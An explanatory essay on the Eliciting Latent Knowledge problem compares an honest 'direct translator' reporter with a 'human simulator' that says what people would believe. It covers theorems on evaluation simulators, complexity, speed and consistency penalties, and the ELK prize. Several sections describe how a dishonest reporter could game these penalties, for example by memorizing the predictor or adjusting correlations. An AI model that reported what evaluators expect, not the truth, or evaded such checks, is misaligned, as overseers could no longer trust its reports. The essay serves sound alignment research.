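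This seems useful to developers, who cannot see an agent's beliefs but may be able to check its answers. If an infallible video review rewards every correct call, even a referee who sometimes makes mistakes does best by giving his honest opinion. In practice, though, the reward depends on an evaluator's verdict. Friedl and colleagues add a node for this verdict and give the agent a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it does not.

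Theorem 5.1 applies to evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. For one piece, the agent is 95% sure that there is a bug and 90% sure that the engineer will miss it. The expected reward is 0.9 for answering "correct" and 0.1 for answering "incorrect". An agent that maximizes its reward must therefore answer "correct" even though it believes there is a bug. Under the theorem, every robustly capable agent, meaning one that behaves optimally under every change in conditions it covers, will be an evaluation simulator. Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer presses the wrong button at random in one case out of 20, the most likely verdict is still the true one.

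Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and agreeing with the evaluator. In training, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that always agrees with the evaluator also always gives the true answer. If a training method could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it could produce this one. In situations that fool the evaluator, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer. An honest agent would also perform perfectly in training, so the theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is.

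Economists have designed mechanisms that reward honesty, but Friedl and colleagues argue that training an agent to be honest is a different problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The auction works on people whose preferences are already fixed, and rewards them immediately by giving the winner the item. Training has to shape the agent's preferences so that it stays honest later, when its answers bring no reward.

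Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the assumption that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. With that definition, the theorem's conclusion is close to its premise. In their abstract, they make a broader claim, that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem does not support this claim for methods known to favour some agents over others that behave identically in training. A simplicity prior creates such a preference, and so does a penalty based on how the reporter uses the predictor's internal state. Either might favour the honest agent or the simulator, and the theorem does not show which. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's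 internal workings, to provide better feedback.

The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers share variables. This makes the negative result more striking in one way, because an evaluation simulator can emerge even when there is nothing to translate. But it also leaves out the difficulty of specifying c, which is what makes ontology identification harder than other cases of training an honest agent. Theorem 5.1 further requires that the agent's answers affect the world only through the reward. This would not hold in the SmartVault, where people would use the answers to choose a plan.

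### Where the extra information would come from

To determine the mapping everywhere, a finite set of easy answers would have to carry a surprising amount of information. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, develops this point into an argument. It considers a method that takes labelled easy cases and a suitable predictor, and returns a reporter guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no" and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. People could add the new "yes" cases to the training data, find another suitable predictor and repeat the process. The set of "yes" cases would keep growing without including a mistake. If a suitable predictor always existed, the process could stop only once it had covered every case.

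The post offers this as a reason to doubt that such a method exists, but does not prove that one is impossible. Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, explains the doubt by arguing, like Yudkowsky, that people's values help decide how a concept extends to strange situations. But ARC's training questions are deliberately objective, so the data contain no values a reporter could use to learn how to extend the concepts.

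The discussion of the post includes the example of a surgical robot that turns a dog into its mirror image. All the dog's organs work, but its body can't use any food on Earth, so it starves. The question is whether the dog is healthy after the operation. It obviously would be if the robot had only moved or rotated it. A mirror-image diamond would also be fine, because it would keep everything people value in a diamond. To treat the mirror-image dog and diamond differently, a reporter would apparently have to know what people want from each.

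Several commenters objected to the repeated extension. One pointed out that the set of solved cases can grow forever without covering every case. Suppose the task is to decide whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and each round teaches the reporter to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Every round solves new cases, but even infinitely many rounds teach it only to ignore trailing blanks. Another commenter disputed the assumption that extending the training data adds no mistakes. If the reporter makes one mistake in every 1,024 new cases, half a million extensions will add about 500 mistakes to the training data.

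A more fundamental objection was that repetition cannot create information. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that the original labels support, so it learns nothing from labels it generates itself. The reply in the discussion was that this is true, but the repeated steps might be a slow way of computing that one ideal update. It would still be unclear how much the original labels imply about unfamiliar cases.

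Other commenters questioned whether the reporter needs human values. The post first restricts itself to cases with a clear answer, but its argument about values relies on cases where the concept is in doubt. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in those cases, and a planner could look for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The post already argues that knowing when to stop extending a concept also requires knowledge of people's values. That is a fair worry about the dog, since someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not notice anything ambiguous. It applies much less to ARC's main example, because whether a thief has replaced a diamond with a fake is not a question of values.

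One commenter proposed a simpler argument that does not mention values. If two possible worlds agree on every labelled case but have different right answers for some new case, a method that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to that case in both. The reply was that this argument would also prove that nobody can learn to tell cats from dogs, since any set of labelled pictures fits some other distinction too. People and machines do learn such things, so they must be using something besides the labels.

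When the labels fit more than one rule, the learner's prior determines which one it learns, as another commenter explained with an example about paragliders. Suppose that every licensed pilot in the training data is experienced, and that the only unlicensed pilots are John, Sarah and Kelly, who are all inexperienced. The labels fit both the rule "unlicensed and inexperienced" and the rule "called John, Sarah or Kelly". A learner that favours natural concepts will choose the first rule. It might also notice that licences and experience have always gone together in the data, and decline to judge an experienced pilot who has no licence.

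This is the best answer to the post's question about where the information comes from, but it is less reassuring about c and c*. A list of first names is an unnatural way to classify pilots, but "what a person would believe on seeing this footage" is a natural concept, especially for a predictor that already models people. A simplicity prior favours the intended mapping only if its description is shorter than the indirect mapping's.

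## Why the indirect mapping can have the shorter description

It isn't obvious which of the two reporters has the shorter description. Christiano and colleagues give a reason to expect the direct translator to be shorter, then describe situations in which it would be longer.

The human simulator computes what a person would believe, so its description must contain the person's whole model of the world, including how thieves behave, how often cameras fail and how each of these affects the rest. The direct translator can leave those relationships out because the predictor has already computed what happened. The translator only has to specify which of the predictor's variables correspond to diamonds, thieves and cameras.

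The direct translator has an even bigger advantage if the reporter answers only one kind of question, such as where the diamond is, because the translator then needs definitions for only a few concepts. The simulator still needs most of the human model, because a person's conclusion about the diamond depends on everything else that might explain the footage.

### Where the order flips

The two descriptions contain different parts:

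- human simulator = the human model + a method of inference + a way to read the predicted footage
- direct translator = a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms

Both reporters also need a way to turn a state of the human model into an answer, but this costs them the same.

The length of the simulator's description hardly depends on the size of the predictor, since the footage has the same format whether the predictor uses a thousand variables or a trillion. The translator's description can grow as the predictor models the world in finer detail. ARC's example is a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the reporter has to specify which of them are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the reporter also has to specify how molecules make up a body, and the definition may grow again if the predictor works with atoms or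 fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit to this growth.

Some illustrative numbers show how the order can change. Suppose people use 1,000 concepts, and describing each one and its relationships to other concepts takes 100 bits in the human model. Describing how to do inference and read the footage takes another 6,000 bits, so the simulator is 106,000 bits long.

| Bits to define one concept in the predictor's terms | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
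|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 106,000 | Direct translator, by 86,000 |
| 105 | 105,000 | 106,000 | Direct translator, by 1,000 |
| 107 | 107,000 | 106,000 | Human simulator, by 1,000 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 106,000 | Human simulator, by 94,000 |

Each extra bit halves a description's weight, so only the difference in length matters. In the second row, the direct translator is less than 1% shorter but has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight, or about 10³⁰¹. In the third row, the simulator has the same advantage. Adding two bits to each definition is enough to move nearly all the weight from one reporter to the other. Near the crossover, a rough estimate of the two lengths is therefore useless for predicting which reporter the prior favours.

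A reporter for a single concept would reach the crossover much later. With these numbers, the definition of "diamond" alone would have to exceed 106,000 bits. But if definitions can grow without limit, even this reporter eventually becomes longer than the simulator.

The relevant size is the number of variables in the predictor, not the length of its description. A predictor that applies the same few laws to trillions of particles could have a short description, even though defining a person in terms of those particles takes a great many bits.

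The simulator's description stays the same length only if the human model stays the same. If AI assistants improve people's understanding, the simulator has more to describe, which might keep its description longer than the direct mapping's for a while. But there may be a limit to the complexity of what people can discover, and if the assistants share parameters with the predictor, the reporter may be able to reuse much of the assistants' description.

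### Cells and moving objects

Christiano and colleagues return to Conway's Game of Life to make the argument more precise. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor again tracks individual cells, while people think in terms of objects and see only the number of living cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block.

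Their model has seven types of object. "Active" regions grow and shrink at random, "Stable" ones stay still, and the other five types are labelled A to E. Type D objects have size 5 and move diagonally at speed 1, while type E objects have size 13 and move horizontally or vertically at speed 2. An Active region emits a type D object on 2% of steps and a type E object on 0.1%.

To estimate how likely a D is at a given place and time, the direct translator looks for a D's cell pattern in the predictor's histories. The human simulator instead infers objects from the cell counts, as a person would.

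Christiano and colleagues assume that extracting the counts and checking whether a history contains a given pattern or object are simple operations. Which mapping has the shorter description then depends on the lengths of the translator's list of cell patterns and the simulator's rules for how objects behave. The length of a written-out pattern is proportional to its number of cells. The rules grow more slowly with object size, because "moves diagonally at speed 1" takes no longer to state for a huge object than for a tiny one.

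Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five labelled objects fits in a square of k by k cells, and that the translator uses one bit per cell. The translator's list then takes 5k² bits. Suppose also that the simulator needs 200 bits for inference, plus 60 bits for each object's behaviour and 2 log₂ k bits for each object's size. The simulator then takes 500 + 10 log₂ k bits in total.

| Width of each pattern (k) | Direct translator | Human simulator |
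|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | 80 bits | 520 bits |
| 16 cells | 1,280 bits | 540 bits |
| 1,024 cells | 5,242,880 bits | 600 bits |

The simulator's description becomes shorter than the translator's when the width increases from 10 to 11 cells. The prior favours the translator by a factor of 2⁴⁴⁰ at a width of 4, and the simulator by a factor of 2⁷⁴⁰ at a width of 16.

ARC claims only that the translator could be longer if the objects are large enough. None of the five labelled objects in its example has more than 13 cells, so the translator is probably shorter there. The example shows how the two lengths would grow, but it doesn't include a world in which the simulator is shorter.

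*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* reaches a similar conclusion more quickly. It assumes that an AI must learn the true rules to make good predictions and the human model to answer questions phrased in human terms. Once it has both, the indirect mapping needs only a few more bits. The second assumption is too strong, because to answer honestly the AI must know which cells people would count as a glider, but not how often people expect gliders to appear. ARC's later comparison avoids this problem by including people's rules in the simulator's description length.

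### Describing a pattern by its behaviour

The translator's length is proportional to the number of cells only if its description lists them. The description could instead specify the pattern's behaviour. Eppstein's *Searching for Spaceships* defines a spaceship as a pattern that reappears in a different position after some number of generations. The glider is the smallest spaceship in Life, according to the LifeWiki page *Tutorials/Glider syntheses*.

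The phrase "the smallest spaceship" identifies the glider without listing its cells. A short program could go through patterns in order of size, run each for a fixed number of steps, and stop when one reappeared in a different place. The program would be almost as short if the smallest spaceship had a million cells. Identifying a different spaceship might require adding its speed and direction, but that would still take far fewer bits than a picture of it.

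The disadvantage is that the program may have to run for a very long time. Spaceships can be hard to find, even though checking whether a given pattern is one is easy. Eppstein reports that people discovered the glider by following the evolution of one of the 21 connected patterns with at most five living cells. In 1996 Tim Coe found a spaceship that moves one cell every five generations, but the search took 38 weeks of processor time. Eppstein's program found one that moves two cells every seven generations, in a space of 2¹²⁶ states, most of which the search could never reach.

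Eppstein also believed that large spaceships with long periods and little internal structure existed, but knew of no examples and no effective way to find them. These patterns take the most bits to write out, so they are the cases where ARC's length comparison most favours the simulator. A short description of the right pattern may exist in these cases, but finding the pattern from it may be impractical.

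Whether this matters depends on what the prior penalizes. If it penalizes only description length, it ignores the computation the search requires, and the short description largely removes the simulator's advantage. A trained network, however, has limited time to answer a question, so it would have to store the pattern in its parameters, which makes the description long again. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could do the search once, before it sees the situation it has to answer questions about. This would avoid repeating the search for every question, but the initial search would still require computation.

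They apply the same idea to diamonds. Suppose the predictor reasons in terms of quarks. A reporter's description might specify only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the Earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. Training would then search for a configuration that fits these facts, and people could use their other beliefs about diamonds to check the result. This description could be shorter than the human simulator's, because a few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, while the human simulator needs everything a person knows about them.

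The main difficulty is that the search might find the human simulator instead. People believe diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, so a function that identifies whatever a person would take for a diamond could fit those beliefs too. In the Game of Life, we could exclude that function by considering only fixed patterns of cells. This restriction is easy to state because we know the predictor's state is a grid. Nobody knows how to write a similar restriction for an unfamiliar neural network. Christiano and colleagues consider having the training process learn one, but they aren't sure a simple one exists.

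### Comparing the mapping with the human model

Christiano's earlier essay on world model mismatches compares the lengths in more detail. Both ways of answering need the AI's world model W′ and a way to turn human concepts into answers. The intended method also needs c, while the indirect method needs the human model W. But W and W′ describe the same world, so someone who already has W′ can rule out many candidates for W. In ordinary situations, for example, the two models should assign roughly the same probabilities to what the camera shows. Christiano therefore compares

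the bits needed for c, given W′

with

the bits needed for W, given W′ and the requirement that the two models agree in this way.

This can reverse the result. Suppose c takes 80,000 bits and W takes 100,000 from scratch, so the intended method looks shorter by 20,000 bits. If only one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates for W agrees with W′ about ordinary footage, W needs only another 60,000 bits, and the intended method is longer by 20,000.

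Christiano then observes that W′ and c together determine most of W, since translating the AI's histories into human terms gives a set of human histories and their probabilities. Choosing c is thus a roundabout way of choosing W, and Christiano suspects it is no better than choosing a simple W that agrees with W′. If people arrived at their model by looking for a simple one that predicts well, a simplicity prior over human models should already be close to ideal. There is no particular reason to expect choosing c to produce models that are as good.

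He called this whole argument somewhat shaky and wanted to check it by working through specific examples of W, W′ and c. The claim about how people arrived at their model seems especially doubtful. People get many of their concepts from evolution and culture, and they may keep a concept because it helps them act, even if it does little to simplify their picture of the world.

Christiano also considered a reply, which is that c might pay for itself. Suppose a system needs W as well as c, perhaps because it has to predict what people will do. The bits it spends on c then reduce the number it needs for W. A standard result in information theory, the chain rule, shows how much this can help. If W′ is already known, and ignoring small terms,

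bits for c + bits for W given c = bits for W + bits for c given W.

Both sides give the length of a description that contains c and W. Compared with a system that contains only W, the honest system needs extra bits only for c given W. So a shorter description of W fully offsets the bits used for c if the two world models already determine c, meaning that a very short test can pick out the right mapping given both models.

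The reply is therefore closely related to defining the glider by its behaviour. If a 500-bit test identified c from the two models, a system with both W and c would need 60,500 bits in the example above, only 500 more than the system with W alone. But then c on its own could take no more than 60,500 bits, which contradicts the assumption that it takes 80,000. With the original numbers, describing c must take at least 20,000 bits even given W. So people who disagree about whether including c saves more bits than it adds are disagreeing about how much information it takes to match the two models.

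Christiano found it a bit implausible that c would be simple once both models were known, though the later suggestion about identifying diamonds from a few facts depends on something similar. The chain rule also assumes unlimited computing power. Evan Hubinger worked with Christiano on these ideas and then wrote *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which points out that the equality can fail if one part of a description is a one-way function of another (easy to compute but hard to reverse). The models may then determine c even though no practical system could work it out.

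The direct mapping might also shorten the description of the predictor by enough to offset its own length. If the human model is already known, describing how the predictor's variables correspond to it also gives information about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor and the direct translator could then take fewer bits to describe together than the predictor and the human simulator. This fails if the predictor is already very simple. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, so even a long and accurate list of cell patterns could save almost nothing on their description.

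Besides a few laws, a predictor for our world would have to describe likely starting conditions, including rooms with people in them, and so would include all its information about human psychology. That seems to leave plenty for c to compress, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator would help just as much with the part of the predictor that describes people. Any advantage for the direct translator would therefore have to come from the rest. They doubt that it could, but don't consider the question completely settled.

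### Choice of language and the limits of growth

All these lengths depend on the description language. c is short in a language with a built-in command for finding diamonds in the predictor's state, and c* is short in one with a built-in command for working out what a person would believe on seeing some footage. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes a description's minimum length by at most the length of a program that interprets one language in the other. If that program is 50,000 bits long, the choice of language could easily account for the 20,000-bit gap in the example above, but it could not cancel a gap that kept growing.

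It is uncertain whether the gap would keep growing. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example of counting people is not very realistic, and that layers of physics can't be added forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They expect other kinds of mismatch to complicate translation too, and note that the inner workings of deep learning models already look complex enough to make translation difficult.

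This is enough for the breaker in ARC's game, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because nobody has estimated how large a predictor must be before the human simulator has the shorter description. A network's architecture and training also affect which functions it can easily represent, so we need experiments to find out which mapping real networks tend to learn.

### When the predictor already models people

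Although the human simulator has so far had to include its own model of people, it might be able to reuse the predictor's. A predictor that forecasts footage of people must already model much of their behaviour. To imitate human answers, the reporter would then need only a way to find the part of the predictor that represents what a person would say. This argument works even for a small predictor, provided it models people well.

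Christiano gave illustrative numbers for this case in his 2021 proposal for training models to answer honestly. Suppose the world model takes N = 1 trillion bits. Translating its contents into natural language takes another 10,000 bits, while finding the predicted human answer takes only 1,000. An honest system then needs N + 10,000 bits and an imitator needs N + 1,000, which gives the imitator an advantage of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰.

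*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* warns that a system told to "predict what humans think" still has to learn to reason like a person, so the short phrase can make the task seem simpler than it is. This is a good objection if the reporter has to learn that reasoning itself, but a weaker one if the predictor has already learned it, because the reporter may then need only a short instruction to use it. The post also accepts that the direct translator may be much more complex than the human simulator.

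An honest reporter might also be able to reuse the predictor's model of people, because that model must contain a lot of information about what words mean. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this would remove the human simulator's advantage, but gave two cases in which it might not. If the predictor represents people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meaning of a word. If it has a more abstract model of how people turn thoughts into words, that model may include their mistakes, and a reporter that reused it would then make the same mistakes as the human simulator.

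Christiano's proposal was meant to make the honest system's extra 10,000 bits save at least as many bits elsewhere in its description. The system has two output components, or heads, that use the same world model. One answers honestly and the other predicts the human answer. The description has two stages. The first takes N/2 + 11,000 bits and specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest of the world model, but accepts only versions for which the two heads agree on a set of questions with reliable answers.

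The second stage saves bits because it only has to distinguish between the versions that pass. Suppose a randomly chosen model of people would use language correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Requiring agreement then saves 10,000 bits, so the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000 bits. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the imitator. Christiano expected the method to tie at best.

To break the tie, Christiano proposed adding some questions that the ordinary labelling process gets wrong and a more careful process gets right. Imitating the careful process might take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. An imitator that fits all the labels would then need N + 2,000 bits, while the honest system could still use the ordinary process for its second head and need only N + 1,000. He described the assumptions behind this result as somewhat heroic.

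Hubinger found several ways for a dishonest system to get around the method, one of which uses the second stage for a different purpose. An imitator could leave its whole world model to that stage and accept only versions that can predict one part of each training input from another. This condition might determine most of the world model, including how people use language. An honest system could impose the same condition, but requiring the heads to agree would then shorten its description little or no further, and the description would still have to include the translation. Hubinger thought this was probably the most damaging problem for the original proposal.

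A possible fix is to require agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition contains no information about the training data. But people can't correctly answer every possible question, so the method has to skip questions that the modelled person would not understand. The simplest way to pass is then to model a person who understands nothing, because the method skips every question and the heads never have to agree. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to the revised version. The revised version might still work if it required agreement only on basic facts about the world and someone could define those facts without using a model of people.

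Another problem is that the method favours models in which people keep the world simple. It is hard to predict what a person would do after living for a million years. A system could save bits by modelling people as never choosing to live that long, and it would still fit the training data, which contains no such cases. Even dividing the description into two stages may lengthen it, because it takes bits to specify which parts belong in each.

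ARC's 2021 report gives little attention to the reporter reusing the predictor's model of people. If training prevented this, the reporter could still build its own model, and the result might still be shorter than the direct translator. This more basic argument also applies to predictors that do not model people at all. Christiano and colleagues expect that attempts to exploit what the predictor knows about people will lead back to the case where the direct translator competes with a simulator that contains its own human model.

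## Penalties meant to favour the intended mapping, and how each can fail

A regularizer is a penalty that trainers add to the training loss. Training then minimizes

loss on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss on the questions, so the penalty alone decides between them. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out the penalties that Christiano and colleagues propose, because these also depend on how the reporter computes its answers. A penalty on complexity can favour the simulator once the predictor is large enough, but there are other differences between the two reporters that a penalty could exploit.

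### Computation time

Trainers could penalize the time a reporter takes to answer, because the human simulator has to do inference in the person's whole model for even one question, while the direct translator only has to look up some of the predictor's conclusions.

However, a larger predictor gives the translator more to read, while the human model stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, where almost any answer might depend on many of them. If the translator reads a tenth of the nodes at one step each, it takes 10¹² steps. A simulator that needs 10⁹ steps for its inference would be a thousand times faster.

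This objection assumes that inference in the human model takes a fixed amount of computation. Real inference problems are often too hard to solve exactly, so a simulator gives better answers the longer it runs. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and a larger predictor does more of it, so the translator's advantage might grow along with the computation it needs.

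This matters only if the training questions are hard enough that a quick simulator gets some of them wrong. Encrypted text is hard enough, but the predictor could not decode it either, so the translator would have no answer to look up. Trainers need questions that the predictor can answer and a simulator can answer only slowly. Direct translation must also save more time than any shortcut within the simulation. Nobody has shown how to build such a dataset, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule one out, and they found this case more hopeful than the earlier ones.

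If λ is so large that speed counts for nearly everything, the reporter that scores best is a table of memorized training answers, which is useless for new questions. To rule out such a table, trainers would have to penalize complexity too, and the translator would again be penalized for the length of its description.

### Depending on the forecast

The predictor computes the footage last, after computing what will happen in the room. A direct translator can use the earlier results, while a simulator needs the footage. Trainers could let the reporter select which of the predictor's internal values to read, and penalize it for all the computation that produces them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs, which take almost no computation to produce, and repeat the predictor's computation itself without penalty.

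Suppose a robber hides the theft of the diamond with a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the computation reaches the theft. The simulator has to follow the computation until the screen rips, because its answer depends on whether a person will notice.

In ARC's counterexample, the robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering has succeeded, the person is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber takes it. A reporter that predicts what the person will believe can stop at that point and answer "safe", so it does less computation than an honest reporter, which must still work out whether the robber takes the diamond.

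Such a reporter could simulate people only some of the time. It could search for either an argument that the diamond is safe or an argument that the person will believe it is, and stop when it finds one. Either argument gives the right answer in training, so searching for both is faster on average than searching for only one. The reporter might translate honestly in most cases and fail mainly when somebody has disabled the camera in advance.

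### Working with too many predictors

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To decide whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value. That test would be meaningless in a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The simulator needs only the nodes that represent the footage, so it works with many more predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers.

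Nobody can count those predictors directly, so the proposed algorithm searches for the simplest one that works with the reporter. Let |R| be the complexity of the reporter, |M| that of the real predictor, and |M*| that of the simplest alternative. The penalty is then roughly

|R| + |M| − |M*|.

Suppose the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits. A translator of 300,000 bits does not work with any simpler predictor, so its penalty is just its own length, 300,000. A simulator of 100,000 bits also works with a predictor of 200,000 bits, so its penalty is its own length plus the 800,000-bit difference between the predictors, or 900,000. The penalty therefore favours the translator, even though the simulator has the shorter description.

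The simulator could avoid the extra 800,000 by memorizing the real predictor, checking a few random parts of any predictor it receives, and answering nonsense if they don't match. Here the copy would take 1,000,000 bits, more than it saves. But even a huge predictor can have a short description. If that description takes only 10,000 bits, the simulator with its copy takes 110,000 bits and easily beats the translator. The penalty cannot give the translator an advantage larger than |M|, so it helps least when the predictor is simple and the translation is long.

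The simulator may not even need the copy, because the formula depends only on how complex the alternative predictor is. A simulator could store the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits, and answer nonsense whenever a predictor is less complex than that. The search then finds no simpler alternative, and the simulator's penalty falls to about 100,020. To prevent this, the penalty would have to measure how much the reporter reveals about the predictor's contents instead of how small a working predictor can be.

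### Consistency across situations

The human simulator gives whatever answer would convince a person in each situation separately, so trainers could compare its answers across situations. Suppose the vault's actions and the footage are nearly the same in two cases, but tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only when it is visible is probably describing what people can see.

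Complexity theory gives some reason for optimism, because a checker can verify far more with two provers who cannot communicate than with one. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers have to tell matching stories without either knowing what the checker has asked the other. A reporter is in a similar position if it answers about one situation at a time without knowing which others the trainers will compare it with. Honesty might then be the easiest way to stay consistent.

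Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. X is some harmless-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as repeatedly accessing the same memory location, which can corrupt nearby memory and help disable the camera. The predictor models this effect and assigns tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't know what it does, and assigns tampering 1%. Both assign 1% to a successful defence. When X is present, the predictor therefore assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe, and the person assigns about 2%.

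The simulator uses the predictor's footage, so its 50% comes from the predictor, but it uses the person's model to explain that footage. The person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator assigns 25% to each.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
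| Both, according to the reporter | 0.5% | About 0.25% |

The last figure comes from the person's model, in which the probability of both events is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and the probability of at least one is 0.0199. Both therefore happen in about 0.5% of the cases in which the diamond looks safe. Those are half of all cases, so the overall figure is about 0.25%. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the simulator, apparently without halving it, but either number is far below 6%.

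The simulator's answers are anti-correlated because either event is enough to explain the footage. Someone who learns that the camera was hacked no longer needs to suppose that the vault stopped the robber. In the person's own model, the two events also tend to exclude each other in the 2% of cases where the diamond looks safe, but neither happens in the other 98%, and across all cases they are independent. The simulator keeps the person's reasoning about the first group but increases that group's share from 2% to 50%, so the events are no longer independent.

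If the person had overestimated how often the diamond would look safe, the correlation would have been positive, so the trainers have to find out whether to penalize positive or negative correlations. They can ask the reporter about X, tampering, a successful defence and the appearance of safety in many situations, and estimate the probability of each of the 16 combinations. This shows whether the predictor assigns a higher probability to safe-looking footage than the person does. The real events may not be independent, since the vault might have the resources for only one of them, but the simulator would still add a negative correlation that the translator would not.

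A bad reporter could correct for this. It would start with the simulator's answers, look for properties whose correlation would seem suspicious, and adjust the answers until the correlation disappeared. By overcorrecting, it could even look more consistent than the direct translator. Nearly all of this work depends only on the human model, though finding the direction of each correction seems to require running the predictor on several situations. A model of intermediate size might be enough to replace the predictor here. If the human model has N nodes and the predictor has 10¹² × N, a model with 2N nodes could reveal many of the person's errors with very little computation.

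Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They suspect there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise the checks would determine the truth without any preference for simple explanations. They are less sure that cheating is always easy.

Researchers have since tried simpler forms of consistency on language models. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. It did no better than guessing on a test designed to make it fail, in which the "better" poems were the ones that mentioned the sun, because the model didn't already associate the sun with quality. The same paper also shows that consistent labels can be wrong. On a task where the models were much better than people, five annotators gave perfectly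 consistent labels, but only 60% of their labels on the test examples were correct.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several such methods under harder conditions. One method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on a model's internal activity without labels. It compares the activity when "yes" follows a claim with the activity when "no" does, and favours probes that give the two confident, opposite scores. A probe can meet this criterion by tracking either whether the claim is true or whether somebody agrees with it. Canavan and colleagues paired right and wrong solutions to maths problems, and added to the prompt a character who agreed with one of them at random. On another dataset, most methods detected a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement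 was accurate. No method was reliable across all the challenges.

These experiments show that a search for consistency can find a property that is more prominent in the model than truth. They do not test ARC's proposal, which would compare answers about many related situations.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside proposals for solving the problem. Its *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal qualified for a prize if ARC thought it overcame every counterexample published by then. ARC usually needed a new assumption to break a winning proposal, and it did not regard any of the proposals as a solution. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered.

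### Continuity and commuting maps

One winning proposal required the reporter to be continuous. Trainers could penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. This takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt, so by the tenth it takes about two thousandths of a second and happens entirely between two frames. The translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator reports a theft the first nine times and then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe.

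They would need a way to recognize a small change in the world, and the most direct is to look for a small change in the predictor's internal state. But a predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes its meaning. The translator's answers would then change greatly too, and the penalty could favour the simulator. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because the world isn't always smooth. For example, a ball that barely clears a ridge ends up far away from one that barely fails to.

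Christiano had tried a more general condition in his earlier essay on world model mismatches. Let t be a change described in ordinary language, such as "the camera turns slightly to the left". Let f′ apply such changes to states of the AI's model, and let f apply them to states of the human model. The mapping c should then satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Changing the AI's state and then translating it should give the same result as translating it and then making the change. Suppose a hacked camera plays a fixed video of a cat, so the picture stays the same when someone turns the camera. The intended mapping gives "hacked camera, now turned" in either order. The indirect mapping fails this condition because its result depends on the order. If we translate first, it gives a real cat, so turning the camera should move the cat across the picture. If we first turn the camera in the AI's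 model, the picture does not move, and a person who knew that the camera had turned would suspect a fake.

The difficulty is finding f′. People know what turning a camera means in their own model, but not which change to the AI's internal state corresponds to it. If f′ must also be learned, training can produce one that makes the indirect mapping satisfy the condition. Such an f′ could compute what a person would infer from the footage, make the change in the human model, and output an AI state that would produce the resulting footage. Christiano found the condition appealing but could not make it work.

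A related hope is that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* suggests that both might exploit the same unknown facts about physics. One method in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses a similar idea. If several sensors disagree, something like tampering has probably happened, so the method trains a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones. The probe can detect a successful attack on all the sensors only if that attack looks similar inside the network to a partly failed one, so an attack that used a different mechanism might escape detection.

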